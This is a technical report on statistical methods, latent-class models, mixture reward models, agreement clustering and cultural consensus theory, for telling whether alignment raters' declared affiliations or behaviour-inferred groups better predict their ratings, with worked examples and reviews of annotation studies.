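Mara, an invented rater, is a theorist at a laboratory that mostly runs experiments. She gives a new proof 9 out of 10, and her nine experiment-minded colleagues each give it 3, so the laboratory's average is 3.6. An analyst who grouped raters by employer would conclude that the laboratory dislikes the proof, and would underestimate Mara's score by six points if they predicted it from her colleagues' scores.

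Something similar nearly happened to Ngo. Resolution, an organisation that plans to automate alignment research, offered him a job in agent foundations, theoretical work on what it means for a system to pursue goals. During the interviews he had shared a document setting out his concerns about trying to automate alignment research. He accepted the offer, but Resolution later withdrew it for another reason. If he had started work, his employer label would have grouped him with people committed to a plan he had doubts about.

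Mara's own description would work better if the form asks for more than a broad area such as "technical", which she and her nine colleagues would all tick. If it asks whether she is a theorist or an experimentalist, she would be grouped with the theorists, but she may not judge research as they do. Perhaps she works at this laboratory because she thinks a theory is worthless until someone can test it, and would give a 3 to an elegant proof that university theorists would give a 9. The form could include a question about this, such as whether a proof with unrealistic assumptions can still be valuable.

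Nils, another invented rater, has no employer. An analyst could leave him out and lose his ratings, or make him a group of one and treat his careless mistakes as a school's opinion. Grouping all the independent researchers together is tidier but no more informative, because they may have nothing else in common.

A previous employer is a possible substitute, but it can mislead. According to the podcast Manifold, Ngo worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. A governance label would be a poor guide to someone who has since turned to agent foundations. A researcher's funding source can also mislead, since one funder may support several schools at once.

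An observer could assign Nils to a school of thought if he were well known. Ngo's list doesn't depend on employment, but it names only thirteen people, and an observer who had never read Nils's work would be guessing. The developer is left with Nils's own description, and if he has published little, there is almost no way to check it until he starts rating.

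## How latent-class models infer groups from ratings

A latent-class model starts from a table with one row per rater and one column per research output. It assumes that each rater belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, and that each class has its own probability of approving each output. Fitting the model gives estimates of how large each class is, what its members tend to approve, and how likely each rater is to belong to it. The classes are only candidates for schools of thought, since their members may not share criteria.

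### The likelihood

In the simplest case, raters either approve or reject each paper. Xu, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Latent Class Analysis for Dichotomous Responses*, write the log-likelihood of such a table as

ℓ = Σ_i log [ Σ_k ν_k Π_j β_jk^(Y_ij) · (1 − β_jk)^(1 − Y_ij) ]

Here i stands for a rater, j for a paper and k for a class. Y_ij is 1 if rater i approved paper j and 0 if the rater rejected it. ν_k is the share of raters who belong to class k, and the shares add up to 1. β_jk is the probability that a member of class k approves paper j. Because of the exponents, an approval contributes a factor of β_jk to the product and a rejection contributes 1 − β_jk.

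Multiplying over the papers (Π_j) gives the probability that a member of class k would produce rater i's whole row. Because the rater's class is unknown, the formula averages over the classes, weighting each by its share (Σ_k ν_k). Taking the logarithm turns the product over raters into a sum (Σ_i). Fitting the model means searching for the shares and approval rates that maximize ℓ. The analyst has to choose the number of classes beforehand or compare models with different numbers of classes.

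Multiplying probabilities across papers is correct only if ratings are independent within a class, an assumption called local independence. This means that once we know a rater's class, knowing that she approved one paper doesn't help us predict whether she will approve another.

Approvals can be strongly related across the whole panel even if they are unrelated within each class. Suppose 75% of raters belong to a class that approves each of two experimental papers with probability 0.9, and 25% to a class that approves each with probability 0.2. Then 72.5% of raters approve each paper. If approvals were unrelated across the panel, about 53% of raters would approve both, but about 62% do (0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.04). The mixture of classes accounts for the whole difference. Fitting the model works in the other direction, starting from the ratings and attributing any relation between papers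 to classes.

A latent-class model can give wrong results when ratings are related for some reason other than group membership. For instance, two papers might come from the same project, so that anyone who liked one would probably like the other. Gollini and Murphy (2013), in *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data*, warn that when ratings within a class are not independent, the model will suggest more groups than really exist.

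### Expectation-maximization

We could estimate the approval rates by counting if we knew every rater's class, but we need the approval rates to work out each rater's probable class. Expectation-maximization (EM) therefore starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

Suppose papers 1 and 2 are experimental and papers 3 and 4 are theoretical. As a starting guess, class 1 has a share of 0.75 and approval rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while class 2 has a share of 0.25 and approval rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The expectation step calculates each rater's membership probability, written γ_ik, from Bayes' rule:

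γ_ik = ν_k · P(row i | class k) / Σ_h ν_h · P(row i | class h)

A member of class 1 would approve only the first two papers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.5184, and multiplying by the class's share of 0.75 gives 0.3888. For class 2, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0004, and multiplying by its share of 0.25 gives 0.0001. A rater who approves only those two papers therefore has a membership probability in class 1 of 0.3888 / 0.3889, or about 0.9997.

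The table below does the same for an invented panel of eight raters, where 1 means approve and 0 means reject.

| Raters | Papers 1 to 4 | Share × probability, class 1 | Share × probability, class 2 | Membership in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 1 0 0 | 0.3888 | 0.0001 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 | 0.0432 | 0.0004 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 0 | 0.0972 | 0.0009 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.0108 | 0.0036 | 0.75 |
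| 7, 8 | 0 0 1 1 | 0.0003 | 0.1296 | 0.002 |

Rater 6 approved one paper of each type. This row of ratings is equally probable in both classes, so the rater's probability of belonging to class 1 equals class 1's share of raters.

The maximization step re-estimates the shares and rates by counting, with each rater counted partly in each class. The eight membership probabilities add up to 5.74, so the new share of class 1 is 5.74 / 8 = 0.717. The new approval rate of class 1 for paper 2 is the total membership of the raters who approved it (raters 1, 2, 3 and 5, who add up to 3.99) divided by 5.74, which is 0.696. The same calculation for every paper and class gives these values:

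| | Share | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, starting guess | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Class 1, re-estimated | 0.717 | 0.999 | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0.001 |
| Class 2, starting guess | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Class 2, re-estimated | 0.283 | 0.119 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.881 |

The log-likelihood rises from −16.6 to −12.7. The analyst then returns to the expectation step with the new values and continues until the likelihood stops improving.

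Rater 6's probability of belonging to class 1 rises from 0.75 in the first round to 0.94 in the second and 0.998 in the third, although the rater has not rated anything new. Five of the eight approval rates moved closer to 0 or 1, which happens easily when so few people determine them, and rater 6's ratings fit class 1 much better under the new rates. Membership probabilities are calculated as if the estimated rates were exactly right, so on a panel of eight they can greatly overstate how certain a rater's membership is.

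EM never lowers the likelihood, but Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition* that it is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum. Analysts therefore run it from several random starting points. Gollini and Murphy used ten and kept the solution with the highest likelihood. The classes must also start with different approval rates. If both start with the same rates, every rater's membership probabilities equal the class shares, the re-estimated rates are identical, and the classes never separate. Class numbers are arbitrary, so "class 1" in one run may be "class 2" in the next.

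### Few raters and many papers

Busy experts will not rate every paper, but the likelihood can still be computed by leaving out of each rater's product the papers that rater did not score. This assumes that, given the observed ratings, whether a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. *Item selection by Latent Class-based methods* (2014) makes this assumption explicitly. The assumption fails if theorists decline to rate experimental papers they expect to dislike, and the model will then overestimate how highly the theorists' class rates experimental papers.

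A bigger problem is that a panel of alignment raters is likely to have few people and many papers. Statisticians developed these models for surveys with many people and few questions. One of Gollini and Murphy's data sets has 21,574 people and 16 questions. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers and 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each proposal, giving 540 scores. If those had been approvals and rejections, a two-class model would have had to estimate two approval rates per proposal and the share of researchers in one class. That makes 271 numbers, with an average of only two ratings for estimating each approval rate.

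One remedy is to estimate fewer rates. If an analyst sorts the papers into experimental and theoretical and gives each class one rate per type, the model has only five numbers to estimate. But this decides in advance what the schools disagree about, and the model cannot find schools that differ in another way.

Xu and colleagues use the data to choose which rates to merge. They first fit the ordinary model, then, for each question, try merging classes with neighbouring approval rates. They keep a merger if it improves a criterion that penalises extra parameters. On a panel of raters, this would leave one rate for a paper that both schools judge alike and two for a paper that divides them, which would also show what the schools disagree about. However, the method takes the membership probabilities from the initial fit, and the proof that it finds the right mergers applies as the number of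 respondents grows very large, so it offers little reassurance about a panel of ten.

### Graded scores and severity

With scores from 1 to 10, the model can describe how far each score departs from what the paper deserves. The earlier formula for a rater's score carries over, except that the school is now unobserved. If rater i belongs to class k, then

Y_ij = q_j + s_jk + c_i + e_ij

The four terms are again quality, school effect, severity and random error. Both severity and error follow bell curves around zero, with spreads that the analyst estimates along with everything else. Rater i's contribution to the likelihood becomes

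L_i = Σ_k ν_k ∫ [ Π_j f(Y_ij − q_j − s_jk − c) ] g(c) dc

where f is the bell curve for the errors and g the one for severity. The integral averages over every severity the rater might have, just as the sum averages over classes.

Without further conditions, adding a point to a paper's quality and subtracting it from every school's effect on that paper would leave all predicted scores the same. So the analyst requires the school effects on each paper, weighted by the class shares, to add up to zero. Each school's effects must also average zero over all the papers, so the severity term includes any general harshness by a school.

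A latent-class model without a term for rater severity can separate raters who differ only in strictness. Suppose six raters agree on the order of four papers and the gaps between them, but three give scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5 while the other three give 5, 4, 3 and 2. A two-class model without a severity term fits these scores perfectly by putting the lenient raters in one class and the strict raters in the other. If errors have a standard deviation of one point, a strict rater's four scores are about 66 million times as probable in the strict class as in the lenient one, so the membership probabilities are practically 1. With a severity term, the model needs only one class.

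The problem is just as serious with approvals and rejections, where a strict rater rejects more papers of every kind. One solution, the mixture Rasch model, sets the probability of approval in class k at

P(Y_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_i − d_jk)))

where t_i is the rater's leniency and d_jk is how hard it is for paper j to win approval from class k. Two raters from the same class with leniencies of +1 and −1 would approve a paper with d_jk = 0 with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. They differ on every paper in the same direction, so the model doesn't need a second class to explain them.

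Gollini and Murphy use a more general version, in which leniency is a continuous trait that can affect some answers more than others. This flexibility can be harmful when the goal is to correct for leniency. If the trait can raise a rater's approval of experiments while lowering approval of theory, it no longer measures leniency and instead accounts for the disagreement between schools that the classes were supposed to capture.

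Their results also show that adding a trait does not always reduce the number of groups. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters; lower is better. In a survey of older people's disabilities, the plain latent-class model's BIC was still improving at eleven classes, the most they tried, while the best model with one trait had ten. In the votes of 435 members of the US House of Representatives on 16 issues in 1984, the plain model did best with three classes, but the model they selected had four classes and two traits.

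In that model, one class consisted mainly of Republicans, two mainly of Democrats, and a small one contained members of both parties. The classes therefore partly recovered a declared affiliation that the model had not used. The paper reports that BIC favours these four classes, but its table gives a slightly better value (9,696 against 9,700) to a model with no classes and three traits.

No model can separate how strict raters are from how good the papers are unless the raters score some of the same papers. If one set of raters scores papers 1 to 10 and averages 4, while another set scores papers 11 to 20 and averages 7, the first set may be stricter or its papers may be worse. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by having every rater score a few of the same papers.

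### Choices between two outputs

When raters choose between two outputs instead of scoring them, the usual model is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring output a to output b on task x is

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, the output's position on a hidden scale of quality. Only differences in reward affect the choice, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) emphasise in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind such training. A rater's severity therefore doesn't affect the choice, since a strict rater subtracts the same amount from both outputs. But the developer loses some information, because a choice can't show that both outputs were bad.

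A single reward scale cannot fit raters with opposing preferences. Suppose outputs A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for 75% of raters, and 0, 2 and 4 for the other 25%. Across all raters, A beats B in 69% of choices, and B beats C in 69%. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits those two figures must predict that A beats C 83% of the time. The true figure is 74%, so no single set of rewards matches all three figures.

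Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a general result of this kind, under which one Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data removes when preferences come from several subpopulations. The error grows as the subpopulations' preferences move further apart. Their alternative is a mixture of K Bradley-Terry models:

P(a preferred to b | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b))

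Each class k has its own reward function r_k, and w_k(x) is the weight of class k on task x. A small neural network computes these weights from the task, so one reward function can dominate for jokes and another for scientific explanations. Shen and colleagues train the reward functions and the network on ordinary choices between two responses, without defining the classes in advance.

They tested whether the learned reward functions matched known criteria. They took two data sets in which people had rated responses on several criteria, such as helpfulness, verbosity and humour, turned the ratings on each criterion into choices, and mixed the choices together. For each criterion, they then picked the reward function that predicted it best. The average accuracy was 92% on one data set and 81% on the other, which they report as relative gains of 40% and about 7% over a single reward model.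 Picking the best of several functions for each criterion somewhat inflates the mixture's accuracy. The test shows that a mixture can separate blended criteria, but it is little evidence about schools of thought, because the classes here correspond to criteria and not to people.

In MiCRo, the hidden class belongs to a single choice, so two choices by the same rater can come from different classes. Finding schools requires one class per rater, which means multiplying over all of a rater's choices before averaging over the classes:

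L_i = Σ_k ν_k Π_t σ(r_k(x_t, a_t) − r_k(x_t, b_t))

where t runs over rater i's choices, and a_t is the output the rater preferred. The change matters because evidence about a person accumulates. Suppose the smaller class, with a share of 0.25, prefers B-like outputs to A-like ones by two points of reward, and the larger class has the opposite preference. A rater who chooses the B-like output once has a probability of 0.71 of belonging to the smaller class. After two such choices it is 0.95, and after three 0.99. If each choice has its own class, the probability stays at 0.71 every time.

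MiCRo's training also includes a penalty that pulls the class weights towards equality, so that no single reward function dominates. This makes sense if the aim is a varied set of reward functions, but it would make the weights a poor estimate of how many raters belong to each school, particularly when one school is much smaller than the other.

Pairwise choices remove the effect of a rater's severity but not of a rater's carelessness. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the difference in reward by a reliability parameter for each rater. Raters with a value near zero choose almost at random, while those with a high value nearly always pick the output with the higher reward. This parameter can prevent careless raters from being mistaken for a school. But if the model has only one reward function, a rater from a rival school will receive a reliability near or even below zero and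 look incompetent.

### Clustering on pairwise agreement

A simpler method compares raters directly with one another. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, developed a version for people who label texts for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. For each pair of annotators, they find the texts that both labelled and calculate Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance:

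κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

One method treats 1 − κ as the distance between two annotators, where κ measures their agreement. It then applies k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of compact clusters. For a data set in Nigerian Pidgin, this method sorted eleven annotators into clusters of three, three and five.

Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters equal to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one text, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. This suits their purpose of training one model per cluster instead of one per annotator, but it doesn't estimate how many perspectives exist. On Baig and colleagues' panel of ten researchers, four of whom scored each proposal, the rule would give three or four clusters even if all ten thought alike.

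Kappa also depends on how strict raters are. Suppose three raters judge eight papers. Olga approves papers 1 to 6. Pavel ranks the papers in the same order but is stricter, so he approves only 1 and 2. Rosa is as strict as Pavel but has different tastes, and approves 1 and 7. Pavel's kappa is 0.2 with Olga and 0.33 with Rosa, so a clustering program would group him with Rosa, even though she approves a paper that both he and Olga reject. Subtracting averages works for graded scores but doesn't help when raters only approve or reject.

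Comparing pairs of raters directly also requires many shared papers. On Baig and colleagues' panel, each pair of researchers had scored an average of 18 proposals in common. If the scores had been approvals and rejections, a kappa based on 18 proposals would have a standard error of roughly 0.24, so even a kappa of 0.4 would be hard to distinguish from chance agreement. A latent-class model can compare two raters who have read none of the same papers, because it compares each of them with the classes. This advantage depends on having enough raters to estimate the classes well.

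### Cultural consensus theory

Cultural consensus theory approaches agreement from anthropology. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in the 1980s for a fieldworker who asks people questions about their own culture without knowing the answers. In their model for yes-or-no questions, person i knows the culturally correct answer with probability D_i, called competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people then give the same answer with probability

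D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / 2

After correction for chance, the agreement between two people i and j is the product of their competences, D_i D_j. A researcher can therefore work out competence from agreement alone. If the corrected agreements among three people are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the only competences that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The researcher can then estimate the correct answers, giving more weight to the more competent people.

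Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use a version for graded answers. They calculate the correlation between every pair of respondents and extract the main pattern in the resulting matrix (its first eigenvector). A respondent's competence is how strongly they follow that pattern, and each consensus answer is the average of the respondents' answers, weighted by competence. Pothugunta and Lalor stress that high competence means closeness to the majority's pattern of answers, not better knowledge.

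All of this assumes one shared set of correct answers. The usual check compares the first and second eigenvalues of the agreement matrix, which measure the strength of its main pattern and its second strongest. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the rule that a ratio of first to second above 3 indicates a single culture.

This rule can easily miss a minority school. Suppose six raters agree perfectly with one another, two others agree perfectly with each other, and the two groups' ratings are uncorrelated. The eigenvalues are 6 and 2, so the ratio is 3. With groups of seven and one, the ratio would be 7. An analyst applying the theory would then infer a single culture, assign the lone dissenter a competence of zero, and take the majority's answers as correct.

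Schools that directly oppose each other cause a different problem. In this report's first example, six experiment-minded raters and two theory-minded raters ranked two outputs in opposite order. The ratio for their scores is nearly 200 because a single pattern, which six raters follow and two reverse, explains almost everything. The theorists' reversed position appears only as a minus sign in the eigenvector. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence discards the sign, so all eight raters would receive nearly the same competence and the "consensus" would be close to the plain average. An analyst should therefore check the signs before trusting the ratio.

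Later work allows more than one consensus truth. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model for continuous answers, by Anders, Batchelder and colleagues, in which each culture has its own set of correct answers. The model also estimates each respondent's knowledge and response bias, and the difficulty of each question. It is similar to the latent-class model for graded scores, with response bias corresponding to severity.

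The extended theory adds competence, which allows some members of a school to represent it better than others. This is useful if alignment raters score low on competence because they are careless, but harmful if they score low because they combine ideas from two schools, since the model would then give the least weight to some of the panel's most independent judgements.

### Employer as a predictor of class

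The models so far ignore declared affiliation, but they can include it without making it decide anyone's group. Instead of giving every rater the same class shares, the analyst lets the shares depend on what the rater has declared:

ν_ik = exp(a_k + b_k x_i) / Σ_h exp(a_h + b_h x_i)

Here x_i is 1 if rater i works for employer X and 0 if the rater works for employer Y, a_k sets the share of class k at employer Y, and b_k adjusts that share for employer X. Further employers or other declared labels each add a term to the formula. MiCRo similarly lets its class weights depend on the task. The maximization step sets each class's share at an employer to the average probability that the employer's raters belong to that class.

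Suppose 90% of raters at employer X and 50% of those at employer Y belong to class 1, and the approval rates are the same as in the starting guess above. The probability that a rater belongs to class 1 then depends on both their employer and their ratings.

| Ratings so far | Employer X | Employer Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 1 0 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9992 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0.007 | 0.0008 |

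The employer determines the probability before a rater has scored anything and when the ratings are uninformative, as in the second row. In the other rows, four ratings almost completely outweigh the employer. For Mara, the theorist whose nine colleagues all prefer experiments, the probability of being in the experimentalists' class would start at 0.9 and fall to 0.007 if she approved only the two theoretical papers. For Nils, who has no employer, the model could start from each class's share of the whole panel.

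The analyst can also use the b_k terms to test directly whether employer predicts school. If setting them to zero barely worsens the fit, employer adds little. But this test would need many raters per employer. If the true share of an employer's raters in one class is 0.75, an estimate from five raters has a standard error of about 0.19, even if the analyst knows every rater's class.

The model assumes that an employer affects ratings only by making some classes more common. This assumption fails if raters favour papers by their own colleagues, because two members of the same class will then rate a paper differently when only one of them works with its authors. The model may then create a separate class for those colleagues. Liu and colleagues describe models without classes, in which information about a rater directly changes the reward function. Such a model could capture favouritism, but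 it would not show whether the raters at one employer form two distinct groups.

Including employer in the model can help predict how a new rater will score, provided the panel is large enough. But to check whether declared and inferred groups coincide, the analyst should fit the classes without employer and compare afterwards. Otherwise employer will influence which class each rater is assigned to, especially for raters with few ratings, and the two groupings will look more alike than they are.

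## Declared and inferred groups compared on annotation data

Annotators, who label texts so that developers can train AI models, are the well-studied group most similar to alignment raters. An annotator might decide whether a comment is toxic or how polite an email is. Annotators often disagree, and several public data sets record who gave each label, along with that person's age, gender, education and sometimes politics. Researchers can therefore compare groups based on background with groups based on how people label.

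An annotation data set can include thousands of annotators, whereas Baig and colleagues had ten alignment researchers. Annotators' tasks are short, often rating a single tweet, and their judgements rely little on theory. An annotator who finds a comment offensive is reporting a reaction, while an alignment rater's score may depend on expectations about AI systems that nobody has built.

### What background adds to a person's own labels

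The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men call a comment toxic. With thousands of annotators this difference would be highly significant, but someone who guessed each person's label from gender would still be wrong 40% of the time.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tests how much annotators' backgrounds help predict their individual labels. The data were 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 American annotators gave to 22,360 online comments, or about 22 labels per person. In the baseline, a shared language model reads each comment, and each annotator has a separate final layer trained on that person's own labels. A second version adds a layer for each gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. A third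 version keeps these layers but shuffles the annotators among the groups.

The scores below are macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of a model's calls that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the two labels. A perfect score is 100, and calling every comment toxic would score about 41.

| Annotators | Own labels only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
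|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Bachelor's degree | 66.16 | 66.23 | 66.80 |
| Some college, no degree | 58.65 | 59.40 | 59.99 |

Adding real age groups seems to raise the score for the youngest annotators by a point, but probably only because of the extra layers or chance, since shuffled groups raise it slightly more. Orlikowski and colleagues report no significant gain from background. In their appendix, they count the gain for people with some college and no degree as significant in two of twelve test folds, but shuffled groups scored even higher for those people.

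Every version had already learned from each person's own labels, so the experiment measured only what background adds to them. It doesn't show that background is irrelevant. The comments were also toxic in many different ways, and the researchers expect larger gains on comments about the groups being modelled.

A follow-up also tested background without individual labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five data sets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, with the kind of output layer that reward models use. The model received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an annotator ID number, or with both. They trained each version 30 times.

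When the texts were new but the model had already seen the annotators, including their background improved predictions on all five tasks. Including their ID numbers improved predictions much more, and adding background to the ID made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, neither gave noticeably better predictions than the text alone. The ID couldn't help because the model had never seen it, but background could have helped if the model had learned how it relates to people's judgements.

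This seems to be because many annotators were the only person in the data with their combination of attributes. Background helped most for these people and didn't consistently help for people with common combinations. The model was apparently using background to identify individual annotators and recall how they label. Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possibility, that people with rare combinations have had experiences that affect their judgements more. The test on new annotators can't rule this out, because the model had no earlier examples of a new annotator's rare combination to learn from. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues with the opposite result, in which background helped and IDs did worse than text alone.

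On an alignment panel, employer labels could easily end up identifying individual raters. In CaML's survey, no two of the 14 panellists had the same employer. A model trained on such a panel's ratings and each rater's employer might predict those raters' scores on new papers well, yet be of no use for predicting a fifteenth rater's scores.

### Whether richer labels help

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the 2023 result. They argue that single attributes are too coarse, and that a separate layer for each annotator can't learn much from about 20 labels. Their model instead combines attributes, including education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality. It turns each annotator's attributes into a list of numbers. An extra term in the training objective moves two annotators' lists closer together when the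 annotators give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree.

They tested it on a hate speech data set and on the same source of toxicity labels as the 2023 study. These F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and are calculated only for the "hateful" or "toxic" label.

| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate layer for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
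| Text and background, simple encoding | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and background, with the extra training term | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Background seems to make a small difference on hate speech, and its size depends on which language model encodes the text. With BERT, the text-only model scores 0.698 and the full model 0.708. With RoBERTa, the scores are 0.702 and 0.710. The gain on toxicity is larger and shrinks proportionally less between encoders, from 0.036 with BERT to 0.032 with RoBERTa.

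The baselines in the table are also very weak. Calling every test text hateful would score 0.60, and calling every text toxic would score 0.62, so the best toxicity model is less than 0.03 ahead of a rule that ignores both the text and the annotator. F1 on a single label rewards models for predicting that label often. Zhang and Çöltekin also report ROC curves, which don't depend on a single cut-off, and the models with background do better on these too.

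A harder problem is that the training and test sets contain different texts but share many annotators. The published counts imply that at least 2,262 of the 2,263 annotators in the hate speech test set were also in the training set, as were about two thirds of those in the toxicity test set. With so many background attributes, many combinations probably belong to only one person, so the model could again be using background to identify individual annotators. A model given annotator ID numbers instead of background would have helped to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

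The paper also reports that annotators with similar lists of numbers tend to have the same level of education. On hate speech, 63% of an annotator's nearest neighbours share the annotator's level of education, compared with 24% expected by chance. Zhang and Çöltekin take this to suggest that education is strongly associated with people's perspectives. But the model computes the lists from annotators' backgrounds, so two people with the same education would tend to be close together even if they judged texts very differently.

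Their criticism of separate layers has better support. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) predicted individual annotators' labels on three data sets about offensive language and irony. Separate layers did worse on all three than a model trained only on majority labels, with the largest gap being 61.9 against 66.8. A third model, which gave each annotator a learned list of numbers and shared everything else, scored 69.7 on the same data as that largest gap. A person's own labels can therefore be useful even when there are few of them, provided the model doesn't have to learn too much from them.

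The 2023 study may therefore have made poor use of individual labels. This objection applies less to the 2025 study, because all its annotators share one model and one output layer, and it still found that background added almost nothing beyond the annotator's ID.

### Groups found in annotators' behaviour

In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) left annotators' background information out of training and used it only to check the inferred groups afterwards. In one of their data sets, 784 annotators judged whether news sentences were politically biased. In the other, 398 annotators said whether they agreed with sentences about global warming.

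They first trained a model to predict each annotator's label from the text and the annotator's ID. They then reduced the model's internal representation of each prediction to a few dimensions and clustered the results. After comparing six model designs and several clustering methods, they preferred a combination that gave 19 clusters for media bias and 15 for global warming. They chose these numbers to maximise the separation between clusters. Because 19 was the most their search allowed, the media bias data may have no natural number of groups in that range.

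Some clusters did correspond to annotators' backgrounds. The researchers counted a cluster as distinctive if its make-up differed by at least 10% from that of the whole data set. Of the 19 media bias clusters, 7 were distinctive in politics and 4 in education. Of the 15 global warming clusters, 6 were distinctive in politics and 3 in education. One global warming cluster was 66% Republican, compared with 21% of all annotators. Grouping annotators by behaviour can therefore recover some political differences without using information about their politics, although most clusters were not politically distinctive.

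These clusters are hard to interpret as schools, because they contain pairs of texts and labels, and one annotator can appear in several of them. Vitsakis and colleagues also warn that the model may have relied on the annotators' ID numbers, which are easier to learn than shared behaviour. Uniform background within a cluster is weak evidence of a school if the cluster is small, because a few people can easily have the same background. Another clustering method divided the media bias data into 862 small clusters with perfect uniformity in politics and education.

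That study never used its clusters to predict anyone's labels. Belay and colleagues predicted labels from clusters of annotators who agreed with one another. They used 40 data sets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, in 18 languages. In 25 of these, every annotator labelled every text and each annotator already counted as a cluster, so the comparison between clusters and individuals covers only the other 15. They used three clusters in each of those, except in Hausa, where they used five.

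The paper compares three ways of combining predictions, each with one part per annotator or one per cluster. The macro F1 scores given here are averages over the 15 data sets, calculated from the published results. A model trained on majority labels averages 52.7.

| Method | Individual annotators | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models that vote | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| One model with several outputs | 54.9 | 65.0 |
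| One model with separate final layers | 57.2 | 64.1 |

Clusters clearly performed better here, but the models were scored on how well they predicted the majority label. The clusters' predictions are combined by a vote, so a cluster that predicted a minority view perfectly could be outvoted every time and not improve the score.

The comparison also lacks an equivalent of shuffled groups, such as clusters made by merging annotators at random. Merging gives each part of the model more labels to learn from, so random merging might have produced much of the same improvement. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, while the smallest cluster had 1,266 labels in the training set. Some of the baselines also seem to have failed altogether. The majority-label model scored 23.5 on Nigerian Pidgin and 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese, almost exactly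 what it would have scored by giving every text the most common label.

### A fair contest

None of these studies compares how well a declared label and an inferred group predict the same unseen individual ratings. A developer with a panel of alignment raters could test this by hiding, say, a quarter of each rater's scores and predicting them from the rest. The baseline prediction would be the paper's quality plus the rater's severity, both estimated from the visible scores. The developer would then add an estimate of how favorably the rater scores that kind of paper, such as theoretical papers, basing it once on the declared label and once on the inferred group.

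| Contender | Where the estimated leaning comes from |
|---|---|
| Declared label | Visible scores of raters with the same label |
| Inferred group | Each class's leaning, weighted by the rater's membership probabilities |
| Both | The same, but with class shares that depend on the declared label |
| Own history | The rater's own visible scores on similar papers |
| Shuffled label | The same method as for the declared label, after shuffling the labels |

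The best method is the one with the smallest average squared error on the hidden scores. The developer should also repeat the comparison with all of some raters' scores hidden, first predicting them from those raters' declared labels alone and then revealing a few of their scores at a time.

The hidden scores must play no part in forming the inferred groups. Suppose a panel tosses coins to decide whether to approve a paper, and an analyst then groups the panelists by their votes. The groups would match the votes on that paper perfectly but predict votes on the next one correctly only half the time. Employer labels would look worse on the first paper simply because nobody chose them to fit its votes.

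With more papers the advantage is less obvious but doesn't disappear. If ten raters' scores are pure noise, a random division into two groups of five will on average account for a ninth of the variation in each paper's scores, because each group's average partly follows its members' errors. There are 126 such divisions, and a clustering program searches for one that fits especially well, so the division it picks will usually account for more. None of these divisions has any real advantage on scores withheld from the program.

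The hidden scores can also leak less directly. If an analyst fits the classes to all the ratings and hides some only when estimating each class's leaning, the analyst has already used the hidden scores to assign raters to classes. Scores also leak if the analyst tries several numbers of classes and reports whichever predicts the hidden scores best. Choosing the number of classes requires a separate set of scores.

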